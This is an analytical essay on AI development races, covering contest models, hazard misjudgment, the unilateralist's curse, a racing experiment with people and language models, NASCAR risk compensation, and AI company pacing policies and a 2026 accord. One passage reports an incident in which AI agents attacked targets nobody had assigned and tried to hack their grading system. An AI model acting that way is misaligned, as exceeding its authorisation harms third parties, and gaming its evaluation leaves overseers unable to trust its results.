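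A small subsidy for a single developer also increases the risk unless the safety tax is low, but a large enough subsidy can bring the risk close to zero. The rival can then barely compete, so the subsidized developer can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that developers value performance only for winning. A developer that wanted powerful AI for its own sake would keep improving performance even without a serious rival.

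### When the improvement is imaginary

Contestants respond to what they believe about the hazard. Suppose that both contestants for a prize of 1,000 think safety research has halved the hazard, when it has not changed. Each raises its effort from 38.6 to 64.4 units, as it would if the hazard had really halved. The risk of disaster rises from 32.0% to 47.5%, while the contestants think it has fallen to 27.5%.

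Underestimating the hazard is more dangerous when the prize is larger, because the direct cost of effort no longer keeps contestants from responding with much more effort. With an unlimited prize, contestants that think the hazard is a fifth of its actual level exert 250 units of effort each. They believe the risk of disaster is 39%, but it is 92%.

Whatever contestants at the ceiling think the hazard is, they adjust their effort until they believe the overall risk is 39%. Outsiders therefore could not tell from that estimate whether the contestants had misjudged the danger. To find the mistake, somebody would have to check how much risk each unit of effort really adds.

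A fixed loss lowers the risk but doesn't correct an underestimate of the hazard. If both contestants would lose 9 times the prize in a disaster and underestimate the hazard fivefold, they believe the risk is 4.9% when it is actually 22%.

Contestants can also overrate a real improvement in safety. Suppose a new technique halves the hazard, but the contestants think it has cut the hazard to a quarter. With an unlimited prize and no fixed loss, they quadruple their effort, and the risk rises from 39% to 63%. If they hadn't noticed the improvement, the risk would have fallen to 22%. People who develop safety techniques therefore have good reason not to exaggerate how well the techniques work.

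### When only one contestant is too optimistic

A mistake by one contestant affects both. Suppose again that the prize is unlimited and there is no fixed loss. One contestant knows the hazard, while the other thinks it is a quarter of its true size. Each knows what the other believes, but neither changes its mind.

| | Effort | Chance of winning | Risk it believes it would run if it won | True risk if it won |
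|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate contestant | 67 | 33% | 49% | 49% |
| Mistaken contestant | 133 | 67% | 28% | 74% |

The contestant that misjudges the danger wins two times in three. The accurate contestant also raises its effort, from 50 units to 67, although it knows exactly how that affects the risk. Its chance of getting an intact prize is about 17%, slightly better than if it had stayed at 50 units. The overall risk of disaster is 65%, compared with 39% if both had known the truth.

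A more decisive contest makes this worse. At a decisiveness of 3, the mistaken contestant wins 74% of the time, at a true risk of 96%. If both contestants would instead lose 9 times the prize in a disaster, the overall risk under the raffle rule is much lower, about 11%, but still more than twice the 4.9% they would run if neither were mistaken.

Jensen and colleagues tested whether a government should subsidize the more careful of two developers that disagreed about how productive safety research was. If only the winner could cause a disaster and the disagreement was large enough, it was safer to subsidize the more careful developer, which thought safety was hard to achieve. When the disagreement was smaller, subsidizing that developer often made disaster more likely.

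This is because a subsidy also changes the rival's behaviour. When the careful developer gets help, the careless one cuts back on safety to keep up. If the careless one gets help instead, it faces less pressure, and the careful one sacrifices less safety in response. Jensen and colleagues found a similar problem when the developers agreed about the technology but one considered disaster more costly. A government would therefore need to know how much the developers disagreed, not just which was more worried.

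### The unilateralist's curse

A related problem arises even when nobody is competing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All members want what is best for the group, but each estimates for itself whether the action would do more good than harm. The member with the highest estimate decides what happens, so the group acts too often.

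Suppose a harmful action has a true value of −1, and each person's estimate of that value has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single person who acts whenever their estimate is positive would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. Among four such people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half, and among ten it is 82%. One historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so before him, but he thought it would "do little harm".

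The group could avoid the curse by sharing information, taking a vote or leaving the decision to one member. Members could also avoid it without communicating if each went ahead only when its estimate was well above zero. In an example where good and bad actions are equally common, the best threshold is 0.54 for a group of two and 1 for a group of four.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history may seem to count against their argument, because mavericks have often done good by acting alone. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may, for other reasons, have discouraged independent action too much.

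Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the first model of an AI race, agrees with the theory but thinks that institutions often solve the problem. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should usually pass the drug on, because later trials are meant to catch that kind of mistake. The curse matters most for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and Armstrong puts future AI in all three categories.

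AI companies want to win as well as to do good, so they are closer to bidders at an auction. The winning bidder tends to be the one that most overestimated the item's value, and sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less. A company that leads the AI race should suspect that it leads partly because it has underestimated the danger. In the worked model, each of two contestants independently has a 50% chance of underestimating the hazard fourfold and is otherwise accurate. In 58% of contests, the winner is a contestant that underestimated the hazard.

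Unlike most safety measures, correcting this mistake benefits the contestant even if its rival does nothing. The mistaken contestant in the table gets an intact prize 18% of the time. If it learned the true hazard while its rival stayed at 67 units, its best effort would be 55 units, which would raise that chance to 26%. It would win less often, but a larger share of its wins would leave the prize intact.

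### What rivals know about each other

Contestants may also misjudge how capable their rivals are. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the race model from *Racing to the Precipice* and compared the same three situations: states know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The states always know how dangerous the technology is, so they can be uncertain only about who is ahead.

A state's performance is again its capability minus its safety. If the two states' performances are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

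e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race.

The race is at least as dangerous when each state knows only its own capability as when no state knows any capability, even its own, because a state that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting safety would help.

Making all capabilities public discourages distant rivals but pushes close ones to compete harder, so its effect on safety depends on how decisive the race is (m). In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where a rival's safe victory is worth 0.1 to the loser, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. At m = 6, a state whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65% of the time. In less decisive races, even closely matched states gain little by cutting safety, so discouraging weaker states matters more.

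Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The paper illustrates the danger of openness with the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. The launch showed the Americans that they were close behind, and they hurried to launch their own satellite, which they did four months later.

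These cases are stronger evidence that information changes how hard states compete than that it changes how careful they are, because a state can build more missiles without building them less safely. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose the cases to illustrate the model, not to test it.

Telling contestants about the danger is different from telling them about each other's progress. In the worked model with an unlimited prize, correcting the one contestant that underestimated the hazard fourfold reduces the risk from 65% to 39%. But accurate good news about the hazard can increase the risk. Two contestants that think the hazard is twice its true level exert 25 units of effort each and run a 22% risk. If they learn the truth, they double their effort and the risk rises to 39%.

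## Evidence from experiments, motor racing and AI companies

The contestants in the models calculate their optimal level of effort and choose it. Real people might hold back much more or much less. The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment in which people raced each other for small sums of money. Racing drivers and AI companies have far more at stake, but nobody can run a controlled experiment on them.

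### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. An Unsafe choice also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

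Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30% chance of ending the race with nothing.

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main regressions cover 338 people and 2,888 decisions. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. The researchers also measured people's general attitude to risk before the race, using a choice between gambles, and it did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

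People did choose Unsafe about eight percentage points more often when the maximum risk was only 10%. This evidence is weaker because the researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how the first players behaved. About 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference in Unsafe choices is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in the regressions, which adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

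The experiment also had no group in which Unsafe development was harmless, so it can show whether people respond to more danger but not how large their self-deterrence is. The prize was the same in every group, so the results can't show how restraint changes when a prize becomes very large.

### Was it a mistake to choose Unsafe?

The payment rules make some risk worthwhile, so choosing Unsafe more than half the time at a 90% maximum risk is less reckless than it looks. Suppose that a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and gets 50 points plus 1 per round, or 59. A player who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and gets 110.4 points, with a 10% chance of losing them all, for an average of about 99. A second Unsafe choice would reduce the average to 89, because one is enough to win and another only adds risk.

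One Unsafe choice is worth so much because a lead of half a step is enough to win the whole prize. But few players had a rival who always chose Safe. The last column of the table is for a more typical rival, who chooses Unsafe at random 56% of the time and doesn't react to what the player does. The calculations use the payment rules for a nine-round race and assume players care only about their average earnings.

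| Maximum risk | Actual Unsafe rate | Expected points for each if both always choose Unsafe | Best number of Unsafe choices against an always-Safe rival | Best number against a typical rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 61 | 6 | 9 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 27 | 1 | 7 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 7 | 1 | 6 |

Even at a 90% maximum risk, a selfish player facing a typical rival would choose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine. Real players chose it less often than that, so their behaviour is poor evidence that they ignored the danger. At a 10% maximum risk, they would have earned the most by choosing Unsafe every time, but they were much more careful.

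Players departed from the theory mainly by responding too little to the size of the risk. As the maximum risk rises from 10% to 90%, the best number of Unsafe choices falls from nine to six, but the actual rate fell by the equivalent of less than one round in nine. Some players may have thought of Unsafe as "risky" without working out how risky it was.

The outcome was still poor for the players. At a 90% maximum risk, two players who chose Unsafe in the same five rounds out of nine would tie and expect 32 points each, compared with 59 if both had always chosen Safe.

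### The rival's last move

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. In the simplest regression that includes it, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. This fits models in which one contestant's recklessness makes others less careful, and suggests that people might slow down if they saw a rival slow down. But the researchers didn't assign the rivals' moves at random, so the two players' choices could be related for other reasons.

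The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 26% lower for each extra step of lead. That result is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant if the regression leaves out each player's first choice. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those further ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. Players who often choose Unsafe also get ahead by doing so, which makes it hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that put a player there.

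The payment rules offer a simpler explanation for the pattern than fear of falling behind, which is how Fernández Domingos and Han interpret it. A player who is going to lose faces no risk of a setback, so each Unsafe choice earns an extra 1.4 points without any risk. Suppose that the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Unsafe. Matching the rival for nine rounds leads to a tie worth 6.8 points on average. Choosing Safe once and Unsafe in the other eight rounds leaves the player half a step behind, with 16.6 points and no risk. A very cautious player would therefore choose Unsafe 89% of the time.

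A laggard in this game risks nothing by being reckless, which seriously limits the experiment as evidence about AGI, where a disaster could kill the losers as well.

### Where theory expected a threshold

The experiment builds on a model by Han, Moniz Pereira and colleagues (2020) in *To Regulate or Not*. Teams in this model race towards a technology that would give the winner a large prize. A careless team moves s times as fast as a careful one but loses everything with probability p. Teams copy the approaches of those that do well.

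The model's main thresholds are easy to derive when the prize is very large and close. Getting the prize faster is assumed to make it proportionally more valuable, because the team can move on to the next race sooner. If the prize counts as 1, and getting it s times as fast makes it worth s, the average payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful team | 1/2 | 0 |
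| Careless team | (1 − p)·s | (1 − p)·s/2 |

Two careful teams do better than two careless ones if p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But carelessness can still spread, because a careless team beats a careful one. If a team is equally likely to meet either kind of rival, it does better by being careful only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

With s at 1.5, as in the experiment, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, carelessness is better for everyone. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off careful, but carelessness tends to win. Above 78%, the danger is high enough for caution to spread by itself. The experiment's three groups, at 10%, 60% and 90%, each fall in a different range, so the model predicts a large increase in caution between 60% and 90%, but people's behaviour didn't change between those two levels.

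This doesn't refute the model, because the same percentage means different things in the two settings. A careless team in the model faces the whole risk, while a player in the experiment could choose Unsafe once in nine rounds and face only a ninth of the maximum. The experiment's race also ended at random, so speed didn't bring the prize sooner.

Fernández Domingos and Han built a second model that matches their own game more closely. Its players can choose Safe every time, choose Unsafe every time, or start with either one and then copy the rival's last move. In equilibrium, players start with Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10% or 60%. At 90%, they start with Safe and then copy the rival. Always choosing Safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can take a single Unsafe step and win with little risk.

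This model also predicts a much sharper change than people showed. At the researchers' main setting, it gives Unsafe rates of 99%, 98% and 2%. The researchers could match the human results more closely by assuming that players had only a very weak tendency to copy successful strategies and often switched at random. But if success influences players so little, a good match is weak evidence that incentives explain their behaviour.

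### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Averaged over the first five rounds and all levels of risk, the seven models chose Unsafe between 17% and 83% of the time, compared with 56% for people. GPT-5-nano chose it least often, at 17%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, and the three Gemini models were at 73% or above.

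The models also differed in how they responded to danger. The table gives the average Unsafe rates of the five models for which Pham and colleagues report results at all three levels of risk. The human rates leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
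| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, as self-deterrence predicts. GPT-5-nano was careful at every risk level, and GPT-5.4-nano did not respond consistently to risk. Claude Opus 5 had the sharpest response, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but this does not mean that it played like a person, because people varied much more than the copies of any one model.

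It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out the state of the race after a new move only 22% of the time, and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. A model with these weaknesses could choose Safe because of the word "safe", without comparing the risks.

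Other results add to this worry. Qwen's choices changed when Pham and colleagues replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, and depended on which letter stood for which choice. The models they told to act as someone with a particular attitude to risk chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often under the boldest description than under the most cautious one. People's own attitudes to risk had almost no effect. The larger models may have understood the game far better than Qwen, but their choices are evidence about those models under particular instructions, not about how people or companies would behave.

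### Racing drivers

Racing drivers are experienced contestants who face real danger. Driving closer to the limit improves a driver's chance of winning but makes a crash more likely. A driver who crashes usually loses the race and may be killed.

In *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, Becker and Huselid (1992) followed drivers across races with different gaps between the prizes for top finishers and those for drivers behind them. Drivers performed better and drove less safely in races with larger gaps. The effect on performance tapered off when the gaps were already large.

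This is roughly what the worked model predicts. A larger gap between winning and losing makes contestants accept more danger, but each further increase in a very large prize adds less effort than the last. The tapering could also have a simpler cause, which is that cars have a top speed. Organizers also don't set prizes at random. The races with the largest gaps may be the most famous ones, which could attract better drivers or more crowded fields.

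Two later studies examined how racing drivers responded when crashes became less dangerous. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used records from NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, and found strong evidence that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Changes in behaviour are much easier to detect in racing records than in national accident statistics, which combine millions of drivers and journeys. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *"Rubbin' Is Racin'"*, found evidence of the same response to the head and neck restraints that NASCAR made compulsory in October 2001, eight months after Dale Earnhardt died in a crash at Daytona.

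If drivers take more risks when crashes hurt less, then fear of injury must have been holding them back before. Risk compensation is therefore some of the best evidence that self-deterrence exists. A liking for speed alone doesn't easily explain it, because the safety equipment didn't make fast driving more enjoyable or raise the prizes.

A neck restraint reduces the fixed loss from a crash, which is the harm beyond losing the race. Unlike the safety research in the previous section, it doesn't reduce the chance of a crash at a given speed. In the version of the worked model where only the winner can suffer the fixed loss, cutting that loss from 9 times the prize to an amount equal to the prize raises the risk of disaster from 3.4% to 17.8%. Disasters become about five times as common, but each causes a ninth of the fixed loss, so a winner's expected fixed loss still falls from about 0.3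 times the prize to about 0.2. An increase in crashes after a safety improvement therefore doesn't show that the improvement failed.

NASCAR tracks began to install energy-absorbing walls in 2002, soon after neck restraints became compulsory, so it is hard to say which change drivers were responding to. Both made crashes less dangerous, so the overlap is less of a problem for judging whether fear restrains drivers than for estimating the effect of any one device.

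A more basic weakness of the comparison with AI is that nobody has experienced the disaster AI companies worry about, whereas drivers learn where the limit is from thousands of laps and many survivable crashes, their own and other people's. Motor racing is good evidence that people restrain themselves when they know a danger well, but it offers little evidence of how they behave when they can only estimate the danger.

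### What AI leaders say about slowing down

AI leaders' public estimates of the risk are high enough that self-deterrence should matter. Amodei has put the chance of things going really badly at 25%, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is also in the race, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 20%. But these figures don't show how much of the risk a company could remove by holding back.

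Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, comes closer to answering that. In Gan's terms, he thinks the value of a month has risen. He argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks today's models can, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

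Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026. The second is an incident in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet.

His plan has three steps:

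1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders check what a company is doing but doesn't limit its speed. The limits come in the second and third steps, which depend on rivals and governments.

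A company might behave this way if it feared disaster but would slow down only when its rival did too, which is the middle case in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Inspection would be a sensible first step for such a company, because hidden progress is one of the things that breaks agreements to slow down. Amodei also says that some kinds of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and would need government support.

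But a company that mainly wanted to protect its position might make the same proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for the race to slow down, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed limit on everyone could help the leader stay ahead. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself, whether or not Amodei is sincere.

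In a second essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If it did so because going faster would have been dangerous, that is self-deterrence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is only partly convinced. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. It is hard to check how much of a lead a company has given up, because nobody knows how far ahead it would otherwise have been.

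The second essay contains some evidence against pure self-interest. Amodei opposes any weakening of AI companies' legal liability for the harm they cause, and wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws than the federal government's. Both positions could cost Anthropic money, but the evidence isn't strong because they could also cost its rivals money.

### Promises that depend on rivals

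Some AI companies' safety policies explicitly depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change to its safeguards and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

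Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar exception. It allowed weaker safeguards if a rival was already creating a serious danger, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier promise to pause with a narrower promise to delay development if it considered itself the leader of the race and thought the risk of disaster was significant.

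The 2024 exception is a version of the argument that others will cause a disaster anyway. That argument fails if the two companies' risks are independent, and OpenAI's condition about overall risk, taken literally, would then rule out most of the exceptions it seems to allow.

The promise to delay only when leading makes sense if the most advanced system alone determines the danger, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but less so if a company in second place can also cause a disaster. It also relies heavily on the company's own judgment of whether it is leading, and in a close race several companies could each decide that another was ahead.

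### The White House accord

About two weeks after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic and five other companies signed the White House accord of September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary and adds oversight by company boards to the internal controls and audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan notes that companies face no penalties for now if they break the agreement. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the accord has four layers of checks in all, and the White House was considering giving them legal force.

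Leaders at four of the six companies had just supported slowing down, but the agreement allowed each company to go as fast as before. This is evidence that concern about disaster was not enough to change their behaviour. It is weaker evidence that they were insincere, because the administration wanted faster development and refusing to sign would not have led to a speed limit.

### Why the companies' conduct fits so many explanations

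A company that believed all its own warnings could behave in this way. If a rival might cause the same disaster, the company might race even for a prize of negative value, while asking for rules that would slow everyone down. Its leaders might also think a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster. Or they might mistakenly believe that their own systems are unusually safe, and be ahead partly because of that mistake.

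A company that believed none of the warnings could still invite inspectors in order to reassure customers, support common rules to protect its lead, and sign a voluntary accord because doing so required very little of it.

Fear of disaster may even be holding the companies back a great deal already. The labs in Gan's main scenario do hold back, but an outsider would just see three companies racing towards a probable disaster. An observer therefore can't tell from the speed of the real race how much the companies are holding back.

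Some future events would be more informative. If a binding limit covered every company and they kept to it willingly, that would suggest rivalry had been the main obstacle. If they lobbied to weaken it, commercial motives or disbelief in the danger would look like more likely explanations. The clearest evidence would be a leading company that slowed down alone, at a large sacrifice, after learning that its technology was more dangerous than it had thought. Anthropic also acted alone in promising to admit evaluators, but that involves a much smaller sacrifice.
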